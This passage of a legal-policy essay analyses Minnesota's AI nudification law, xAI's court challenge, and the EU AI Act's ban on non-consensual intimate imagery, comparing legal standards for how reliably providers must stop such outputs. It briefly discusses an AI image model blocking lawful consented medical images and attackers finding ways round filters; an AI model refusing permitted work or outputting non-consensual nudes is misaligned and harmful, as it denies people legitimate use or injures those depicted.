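Minnesota says the law is neutral because its purpose is to stop a harmful technology, whatever idea a picture expresses. The law treats politicians and pop stars alike, for example. The state also cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule can be neutral even if officials must read a sign to apply it. But officials in Austin were checking whether a sign advertised something at its own location. Officials in Minnesota would be looking for a particular subject, so xAI probably has the better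 argument on this point.

Whether a law is content-neutral or content-based determines how closely a court examines it. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which means the law must serve a substantial public interest that the state would achieve less effectively without it, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A content-based law normally gets strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means that would be equally effective.

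One exception to that pattern is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, although the law singled out sexual material. The Court reasoned that Texas could lawfully keep this material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Minnesota could argue that it, too, is targeting images it may forbid and that any effect on satire is incidental. However, the Texas law lets adults see the material after proving their age, whereas Minnesota's law doesn't let Grok make a nude picture of a person even if she consents.

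### Whether the law is narrow enough

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in protecting people from fake nudes. Its main complaint is that the law is overbroad, which means that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the harmful material. A company whose own conduct a state could punish may still bring this challenge, because a law that reaches too far can frighten other people into silence.

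A law can also be defective because it is vague, meaning that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it however they like. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists overbreadth and content discrimination as the company's legal theories, but not vagueness. Some of the challenged law's wording might still invite that objection. For instance, it is hard to say whether a person who spends an hour rewording requests and combining the results has used "substantial" artistic skill.

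xAI gives several examples of lawful pictures that it thinks the law would catch. Gizmodo describes one of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. Others are a politician as a shirtless strongman, people in swimwear, and nudes of adults who agreed to them.

Minnesota argues that satire is exempt because no reasonable person would take it for fact. But the definition depends on whether people would believe that the intimate part belongs to the person, not on whether they would believe the scene. Nobody would think the two governors had really wrestled, but some people might think the chests were theirs. The state also suggests that the strongman's creator could use Photoshop, since the result would be easier to recognise as fake. But if a picture is obviously fake, the law shouldn't apply to it, whatever tool its creator used.

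Minnesota has a better answer about swimwear. It says that a swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to appear that way, while a fully clothed man whom Grok puts in one has not. Many of the Grok complaints concerned bikinis, so a law that covered only complete nudity would have missed much of the problem. But the state's answer depends on a lack of consent, so it doesn't explain why the law also applies to people who have consented. The state says these people can take a nude photograph instead. It compares them to a teacher in *Green* who couldn't legally use decryption software to copy a film clip but could show the class the same scene with a DVD player. A camera isn't always an adequate substitute, though, because it can't show someone how her body might look after surgery.

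xAI proposes that the state enforce its existing laws against sharing such pictures instead. Minnesota compares this to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Someone has to find a picture before a platform can remove it, and the state cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. It also points to xAI's own figures for 2026, which include about 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests. The company presumably offered these figures to show that it enforces its rules. Minnesota uses them to show how much people were still making while the other laws were in force, which is a fair inference, although a report isn't proof that a picture was illegal.

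Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota's biggest problem may be that it could easily have written a narrower law. It could have added an exception for consent and a defence for providers with good safeguards, and the law would still have protected the woman at the wedding. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the narrowest option.

### Weighing the lawful applications

xAI also has to overcome the way it brought the case. It sued before Minnesota had enforced the law against anyone and asked the court to reject the whole statute, which lawyers call a facial challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that such challenges are hard to win even in free speech cases. The judge has to compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, and the law survives unless the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the others.

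Suppose the law would stop 10,000 pictures a year. If 9,500 were non-consensual nudes and 500 were satire or pictures made with consent, a court would probably leave the law in place, though someone fined over one of the 500 could still argue that the law was invalid as applied to that picture. If the proportions were reversed, a court would probably strike down the whole law.

xAI hasn't provided such numbers. Its complaint refers to "many" constitutionally protected images and mentions kindergarten teachers who use Grok to make dinosaur colouring pages. As the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) notes, the ban doesn't apply to dinosaurs. Only lawful pictures that the law forbids count against it. xAI is in the best position to estimate how many there are, but it told the Canadian Privacy Commissioner that it had no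 reliable way to count harmful images from the standalone Grok. It may therefore find the comparison hard to make.

### What the courts have decided

No court has decided whether House File 1606 violates the First Amendment. The rulings so far concern whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues. A company that wants a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement during a lawsuit, normally has to show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the harm the order would do to the state and the public.

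Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on 31 July to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law before it took effect the next day. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, which suggested to Frank that the harm wasn't immediate. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, citing the same delay and the lack of irreparable harm. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that by 4 September xAI had modified Grok's image tools for users in the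 state.

xAI appealed the same day and asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports that he refused this too. xAI then made the same request to the Eighth Circuit, disputing that it had delayed and saying that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against such pictures, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the appeals court granted the request in a single sentence, without giving reasons.

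The judges who issued that order would normally have considered the appeal's chances, so at least some of them may have thought that xAI had a serious argument. But they could also have disagreed with Frank only about the delay or the harm, and because they didn't explain the order, it isn't a precedent on the First Amendment.

The order is also a little surprising because the Eighth Circuit had recently been strict about delay. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the court refused to suspend a Minnesota law on political deepfakes. The challenger in that case, a state legislator, had waited 16 months, much longer than xAI.

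House File 1606 may still be enforceable against providers other than xAI. News reports describe the law as on hold for everyone, but according to Frank's July order, xAI had asked only for protection from enforcement against itself. The Eighth Circuit appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December, and Carmenaty quotes Ellison's office promising to "vigorously defend the law."

xAI has had less success against a law that required it only to disclose something. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend a California law under which AI developers must publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals." Unlike Frank, this judge did consider the merits and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Courts often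 examine a duty to publish facts about a product less strictly than a ban on expression, although a disclosure law can fail too if it makes a company take a position on a controversial subject.

### The EU's test of proportionality

The EU's new ban on certain AI systems also restricts what an image system may produce. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on freedom of expression if legislation sets them out and they leave the essence of the right intact. The limits must also be necessary and proportionate to a public aim or to protecting other people's rights.

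The European Parliament and Council apply this test to their own ban in its preamble. They accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but say this is justified because the ban protects dignity, privacy and the rights of the child, among other things. They argue that the ban is "closely tailored," citing limits that House File 1606 mostly lacks.

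| | House File 1606 | EU ban on non-consensual intimate material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body parts | Includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast | Mainly exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts; also explicit sexual activity |
| Ordinary bikini edit | Probably covered | Usually not covered |
| Consent | No exception | Puts the picture outside the ban |
| Satire | Exempt only if nobody would believe the body part is real | Exempt if the body is cartoonish or physically impossible |
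| General-purpose provider with good safeguards | Still liable, according to xAI | Complies if its measures are "reasonable and adequate" |

The EU ban is narrower overall but not on every point. Its preamble states that a picture can be realistic even if the scene is absurd. A realistic picture of the two governors as sumo wrestlers could therefore fall under the ban if it showed them from behind, because the costume leaves the buttocks bare.

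This method makes the duty easier to defend than it is in the United States. In an American court, the woman at the wedding counts mainly as a reason for the state to act. Under the Charter she has rights of her own, which a court must weigh against the provider's and the user's. The EU's version is also more carefully drafted, so Minnesota's difficulties can't all be due to the First Amendment.

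A preamble doesn't bind judges, however, and legislators naturally think their own laws are proportionate. In this preamble, they explain how they limited the ban but don't compare it with alternatives such as punishing only users. The EU's Court of Justice could make that comparison if a provider challenged a fine.

Britain applies a similar test under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can usually quash ministers' regulations that breach the Convention. The planned British rules for standalone chatbots would be regulations made by ministers.

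### The bar on general monitoring

The EU's Digital Services Act also limits what governments can require of intermediary services, which carry or host other people's information. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty on these services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

The Court of Justice developed the limit under an earlier law. In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), it rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), it allowed national courts to order the removal of a defamatory post along with identical and equivalent ones. Facebook could find the matching posts with automated tools and didn't have to assess each one anew.

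Whether Article 8 protects a generative provider depends largely on whose output it is. If a picture is the provider's own, as the Munich judges held for Google's summaries, filtering it before delivery is more like a newspaper reading its own pages before printing them than monitoring somebody else's information. The photographs and requests that users send are the users' information, so a duty to search every stored conversation for possible crimes would come much closer to what Article 8 forbids. X can also rely on the article for pictures that its users made elsewhere and posted.

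The bar may also be less of an obstacle for personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), an anonymous user had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs. The Court of Justice held that the website, as a controller of the personal data in its advertisements, had to identify those containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had her consent. Its status as a host didn't exempt it from these duties. The case was about an advertising site, but a provider that edits strangers' photographs would find it hard to justify checking less.

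Data protection law can restrict a provider's checks as well as require them. The preamble to the EU ban mentions tracking and reporting misuse as possible safeguards for a company that controls its own system, but only "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law." A government that required a provider to keep every private conversation in case one proved criminal would probably face a data protection challenge too.

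### Congress and the states

In the United States, Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. It has considered doing this for AI several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a legislative proposal that would override many of them but spare child safety laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, however, so the task force still has to persuade judges. (xAI brought the Minnesota case itself.)

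Two draft bills in 2026 combined pre-emption of state laws with new federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that xAI and other leading developers would be audited twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

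That wording might not affect House File 1606, which regulates the tools a company offers rather than how it develops a model. A provider could reply that it can't comply without retraining its model. xAI would find that hard to argue, because it has told the Minnesota court that it can selectively turn off the relevant image-editing feature.

The other draft came from Senate negotiators in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care might protect the woman at the wedding as much as a state law would, but only if it covered harm to individuals and not only disasters.

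Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026, so states can still regulate AI within the limits of the Constitution and existing federal statutes, including Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws. A provider could use Section 230 against House File 1606 if a court accepted that users alone create the outputs, but the reasoning in *Bouck* weighs against that view. Pre-emption wouldn't settle the free speech dispute, because the First Amendment restricts Congress as well as the states.

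### Reaching a provider abroad

Governments generally claim authority over foreign companies that serve people in their territory. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, and to some providers whose systems run elsewhere but whose outputs are used in the EU. The Digital Services Act covers services offered to people in the EU, and Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar reach. International law broadly accepts such rules when the service has a real connection to the country. A service that generates a fake nude image of a woman in Lyon for a user in Lyon has an obvious connection to France, even if its computers are in Tennessee.

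A duty is harder to enforce against a foreign company. A government has the most influence over one with a local subsidiary, local revenue or paying customers. X has an Irish company, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. American courts traditionally don't collect foreign governments' fines. A federal statute also stops them from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets American free speech standards or the foreign court gave speech at least as much protection.

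A government can also block the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily did with Grok. Blocking doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but it also prevents lawful use, and determined users can often get around it. A democratic government would normally have to show that such a broad measure was proportionate.

A government is also limited in how far outside its borders it can apply its rule. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require a search engine to remove a result worldwide when someone exercises the right to be forgotten, but it didn't forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal. Providers can often avoid the question by restricting a feature by location, as X did with some image generation in January 2026. Such a block only partly protects the woman at the wedding if the stranger is in a country that still allows the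 edit.

Other governments may also retaliate. In December 2025 the US State Department barred a former EU commissioner and several European campaigners from the country, accusing them of pressuring American platforms to censor speech. One of them was the head of CCDH, which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. Such measures make the EU's legal power over X politically harder to use, though they don't remove it.

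### Where the power is settled, contested or weak

| Output | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual images of an identifiable child | Largely settled | Settled |
| Realistic nude of an adult without consent | Strong for sharing, contested for making | Strong, but the ban is untested in court |
| Real adult in a bikini without consent | Contested | Outside the ban, though other duties may apply |
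| False and damaging statement about a person | Settled for damages where there is fault, weak for orders in advance | Strong; courts can order corrections without fault |
| Political satire and election fakes | Weak | Mainly labelling duties |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Contested | Mainly risk duties on large platforms |

American governments have the least power over political material, because it is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Minnesota's law on the same subject remained in force in February 2026, but only because the challenger had waited too long to ask for an injunction. Fake nudes are easier to regulate, since they seriously injure a particular person and most contribute very little to public debate. If House File 1606 fails, Minnesota could probably answer many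 of the objections by adding a consent exception and limiting the law to more explicit pictures.

Text about self-harm is a harder case. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which concerned a man who went online to encourage strangers to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising one. A court might give a chatbot less protection than a person, particularly if it agreed with Minnesota that the chatbot's provider isn't speaking. But a law meant to protect lonely users would be more likely to survive in court if it regulated the service than if it listed the sentences a chatbot may not write. It could, for example, require age checks or a plan for responding when a conversation shows signs of danger.

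## What "control" can mean in a legal duty

A law that makes a provider protect lonely users, or stop its model from undressing strangers, assumes that the provider can control the model. The philosopher Andreas Matthias cast doubt on this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. Applied to a generative model, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
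2. They control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine that has learned from data will do in a particular case.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines, which wasn't realistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't fill.

The third premise is roughly true of the details of a single output. Image models usually start from random noise, so the same request can produce two different pictures, and nobody at the provider could have described the wedding picture in advance. But even without knowing those details, anyone who had watched Grok for an hour in early January could have predicted that it would put a woman in a bikini if a user asked, because it typically did.

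Rare outputs are harder to predict, but the provider can still control how often they occur. A jam factory can't predict which jar will contain a splinter of glass, but its choice of equipment and the number of jars it inspects largely determine how many splinters reach customers. Suppose users send a model a million requests to undress somebody in a picture, and it fulfils 600,000 of them without a filter and 2,000 with one. The provider couldn't have predicted which 2,000 requests would get through, but it could have known that the filter would block nearly all of the 600,000. A legislature can hold the provider responsible for whether it uses the filter without claiming that it foresaw any particular picture.

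Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning after sale, because the manufacturer may not even know how often they fail. By contrast, a hosted image model normally stays the same until its provider installs a new version, which the provider can test first. The argument also has some force when a whole class of harm is new, since nobody can measure how often a harm occurs if they haven't thought of it. But undressing people in pictures wasn't new, as apps for that purpose had been spreading for years before Grok (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

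### Five standards of control

If control means influence over how often something happens, a legislature still has to decide how much influence to demand. It has at least five options.

| Standard | When the provider breaches it | Closest existing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prohibited output | The system produces even one | Minnesota's House File 1606, as xAI reads it |
| Maximum failure rate | More than a fixed share of attempts to get a prohibited output succeed | China's numerical pass marks |
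| Adequate safeguards | Its measures fall short of what it could reasonably have done | The EU ban; California's SB 243 |
| Sound process | It doesn't properly assess, test for, document and review the risks | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act; the Digital Services Act's risk duties |
| Prompt correction | It learns of a prohibited output and doesn't deal with it in time | The Take It Down Act |

A rule against any prohibited output is what lawyers call a duty of result, because the provider breaches it whenever such an output occurs, however careful the provider was. A maximum failure rate is also a duty of result, although the result is a statistic. Duties to have adequate safeguards or a sound process are duties of means, which a provider breaches only if its efforts fall short.

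A provider of a popular service would probably break a rule that allowed no prohibited outputs, even with an excellent filter. If users make n independent attempts to get a prohibited output, and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of prohibited outputs is np and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten million and users make ten million attempts, the expected number is one and the probability of at least one is about 63%.

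A maximum failure rate also needs a precise denominator. Suppose a model receives ten million requests, 10,000 of which seek a prohibited picture, and 1,000 of those succeed. The failure rate is 10% if the denominator is attempts to get a prohibited picture, but 0.01% if it is all requests. A provider that used all requests could lower its reported rate further by attracting more harmless requests.

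California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies a duty of means mainly to text. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. An operator may offer one only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish this protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and it must remind the user every three hours to take a break.

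An operator doesn't automatically break this law if its companion chatbot agrees with a user that their family would be better off without them. The user would have to show that the protocol was missing or inadequate, or that the operator hadn't followed it. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could mean that detection has improved or that more users are in distress, and the number leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have referred someone and didn't.

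Article 55 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to have a sound process. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by having testers attack it. The provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, and xAI has signed the code's chapter on safety and security.

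Much of that chapter concerns how a company organises itself. The eighth commitment requires a provider to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These measures could help prevent fake nudes, but the code singles out four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must look for further systemic risks themselves, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code's effect on fake nudes depends largely on whether a provider counts them as a systemic risk.

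The Take It Down Act contains the clearest duty to correct. Since 19 May 2026, platforms where users share content have had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain now has a 48-hour rule as well, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

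A deadline is easy to check, but Shultz and colleagues criticise rules that depend on victims finding and reporting the pictures. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography.

Removal is also slow compared with generation. At the rate that CCDH estimated for January, Grok would have posted nearly 550,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours, although many of them wouldn't have met the Act's definition of an intimate picture. The Act's duty also applies to the picture rather than the model that made it, so X could remove a picture on time while Grok made a slightly different one from the same photograph. For correcting harmful outputs promptly to count as control over a model, it has to include changing the system so that the same request no longer works.

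### Four cases that separate the standards

The differences between these standards are easiest to see in some awkward cases:

- A determined attacker gets one prohibited picture in ten million attempts.
- A provider releases an image model with no filter, and nobody has misused it yet.
- A provider has immaculate risk assessments, but its model fulfils 30% of requests to undress people.
- A filter blocks nearly all fake nudes, but it also refuses to show a consenting patient how her breast might look after reconstruction.

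| Standard | Determined attacker | Unfiltered model | Perfect paperwork | Blocked medical image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prohibited output | Breach | No breach yet | Breach | No breach |
| Maximum failure rate | No breach | Breach, if regulators test it | Breach | No breach |
| Adequate safeguards | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach, if the provider could have done better | Depends on whether lost lawful uses count |
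| Sound process | No breach | Breach, unless an assessment justified the release | Possibly no breach | No breach |
| Prompt correction | No breach, if the provider fixes the weakness | No breach | No breach until it learns of a picture | No breach |

A provider that let one picture through in ten million attempts would breach only the rule against any prohibited output. That rule seems too harsh, since the only sure way to comply would be to remove the feature, though a legislature might accept that result for some material. The one success might be a fluke that the attacker can't repeat, or the attacker might have found a way round the filter that now works every time. In the second case, the old rate doesn't reliably predict next week's, because later attempts can use the same method. Even a provider with an excellent record should therefore have a duty to correct failures.

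The same strict rule is oddly lenient towards the unfiltered model, because the provider doesn't breach it until someone makes a prohibited picture. A duty to correct doesn't apply before then either, because nobody has anything to report, so regulators would have to wait for a victim. But a duty to have adequate safeguards applies from the day of release, and so does a maximum failure rate if regulators measure it by testing the model rather than counting complaints.

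Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks as well as assess them, so it goes further than a rule about process alone, which a provider could satisfy with paperwork. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. But compliance still depends partly on the providers' own criteria, and Martino Lena objects that nobody makes them disclose or answer for decisions such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. A provider that recorded 30% as an acceptable failure rate could still have all its documents in order.

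Blocking the medical image doesn't clearly breach any of the standards. A rule against any prohibited output, or a maximum failure rate, encourages such blocking, since a model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero. A legislature could set a second limit on wrongful refusals. A test of adequate safeguards is more flexible, because whether a safeguard is reasonable depends partly on its drawbacks, such as the surgeon losing use of the tool.

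### The wording of the EU ban

The EU's ban on certain image systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026, depends on whether they have adequate safeguards. The EU also added a duty to correct. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered the law through the European Parliament, called the ban "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That description is fair for an app that exists to undress people, but the ban applies to a general-purpose model only under several conditions.

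Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The wedding picture probably qualifies if the woman's breasts are visible through the transparent bikini. Making an existing nude photograph more revealing counts as "manipulation", but brightening it doesn't.

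Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. It exempts people who have a lawful reason under national law, which is known as a "without right" defence. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that handle reports of such material, gives criminal investigations and authorised testing as examples of such reasons. Providers need the testing exception because they can hardly show that their filters work if nobody may lawfully try to defeat them.

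Article 5(1a) limits both bans. For a provider, the test has this structure:

The ban applies if I, or if F and R and not S.

- I: making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- F: it is a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
- R: it is a reproducible outcome that doesn't require significant technical modification.
- S: the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards, both to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse.

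Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including any use described in its advertising and instructions. An app that advertises "undress anyone" is therefore illegal regardless of its filters. A company may still offer a system for making intimate pictures of real people who consent, but Recital 12, in the law's preamble, calls for the system to have a way to reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. xAI's terms forbid undressing real people, so a regulator would probably judge Grok by the second half of the test.

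Whether an outcome is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and the functions it gives users, so a button for editing strangers' photographs is relevant even if the same model would be less risky without it. Köver points out that general image generators and chatbots can therefore also fall under the ban. Since January 2026, any provider of a realistic image editor has been able to foresee requests for nudes.

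"Reproducible" is harder to interpret. It presumably excludes a freak result that nobody can obtain again. It can't require the same words to produce the same picture every time, because image models include randomness and almost no output would meet that test. If a request succeeds only 3% of the time, a user who repeats it 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture, and might need only a few minutes. It seems reasonable to call that outcome reproducible.

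The outcome must also occur "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request doesn't modify the system, so a provider can't excuse a weak filter by pointing out that users had to try several wordings. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards is more likely to count as a significant modification. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, this phrase may largely determine how far the provider's duty extends.

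The safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate". Examples in Recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on notices, but a provider doesn't have to do all of them. The European Parliament and Council explain in the same recital that measures must be reasonable for the specific system. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material.

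The provider with perfect paperwork should fail the "demonstrably" requirement, because a documented 30% failure rate shows that it hasn't reduced the risk enough. Matching the state of the art may not be enough either. If the best filter in the industry still lets through one attempt in ten, a provider that uses it hasn't necessarily reduced the risk enough, and it might have to switch off the feature until someone invents a better filter. According to Köver, the ban then applies only to the part of the system that generates the prohibited material, so the provider wouldn't have to withdraw its whole chatbot.

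The phrase "reliably prevent" sounds close to a duty of result. Recital 12 supports a weaker duty, because under it a measure can be adequate if it only reduces the likelihood of harmful output enough. But a recital can't override the article it explains, and comparison with Article 50(2) makes the ban look stricter. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, using methods that are effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The ban contains no such qualification. Still, if legislators had wanted to forbid every failure, they probably wouldn't have written "reasonable and adequate". The most natural reading is that the ban allows occasional failures but not failures that users can count on.

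A system needs safeguards "to correct observed or reported misuse" as well as to prevent it, so a provider with a good filter could still break the law by leaving a known weakness open. Recital 12 extends this to circumvention, and allows for how the provider distributed the system, because a company can change a hosted model more easily than copies on other people's computers. The law sets no deadline like the 48 hours in the Take It Down Act, but two days would be hard to call prompt for a hosted model that is producing fake nude images of thousands of people a day. The word "observed" also gives providers a reason to monitor less, since they would then observe less misuse. Reports from victims and researchers can partly make up for this.

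Deployers have a narrower duty, because they break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. A shop that accidentally gets a nude picture from a swimwear tool hasn't broken it. The stranger at the wedding usually hasn't either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. He would be liable under criminal law instead.

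The EU test gives sensible results in the first three of the awkward cases. A model that an attacker defeats once in ten million attempts is probably lawful, provided that the company corrects any weakness the attacker found. The unfiltered model is illegal from the day it goes on the market, even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet. A system that fails 30% of the time is illegal even if its paperwork is perfect.

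The result is less satisfactory for the blocked medical image. The legislators plainly wanted to protect medical uses. Under Recital 12, the ban doesn't cover medical simulations made with the patient's explicit consent, and there is an allowance for emergencies in which a patient can't consent. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but called for careful drafting so that it wouldn't apply to legitimate uses. The final text largely achieves that, but it only permits providers to offer such images. A cautious company can block them all without breaking the ban, and it risks a large fine only if it blocks too little.

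### The draft guidelines and enforcement

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies. People can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore had to comply for at least five weeks before final guidance could be issued, although they had known the law's wording since the summer.

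The new guidelines will complement those the Commission issued in 2025 on the AI Act's other prohibited practices. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that the earlier guidelines favour a narrow interpretation of the bans, because these bans carry the Act's highest penalties and interfere most with other people's freedoms. The earlier guidelines also treat misuse of a system as a form of use. If authorities read the new ban as narrowly, they would resolve doubts about a word like "reproducible" in the provider's favour. But the guidelines don't bind judges, so the Court of Justice could later take a stricter view.

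The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky explains, the limit is the lower of the two. A small company with a turnover of €2 million from one of the undressing apps that inspired the ban would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, while a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million for an inadequate filter. If an authority could find the small company's owners, the company would also have to stop offering its app in the EU, which would probably hurt it more than the fine.

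National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office. Köver reports that Germany's authority, the Federal Network Agency, has received more than 40 new staff positions to work on the AI Act. But the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 MEPs complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Victims in those countries may still be able to act, because the Commission says that individuals can enforce the bans directly in court as well as complain to an authority.

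The ban can also cover undressing apps that fall outside the Digital Services Act. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out this gap. The Commission is using the two laws together. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services.

### The missing pass mark

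The ban sets no numerical limit on how often a model may fail, so a provider whose model fulfils one in 1,000 requests for fake nudes can't tell from Article 5 whether it is breaking the law. It has to guess what a regulator will consider "adequate", and a wrong guess could cost it 7% of its turnover. Two authorities could also reach different conclusions about similar systems, even though the law is supposed to be the same throughout the EU.

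Victims also have reason to complain, because the state of the art depends largely on what the leading providers choose to do. If they all accept weak filters, each can defend its own by citing the others'. Negligence law has long dealt with this problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that tugboat owners could be at fault for not carrying working radios even if most of their competitors didn't, because a whole industry may have been slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The requirement to reduce the risk "sufficiently" lets European judges reason the same way, but doesn't oblige them to.

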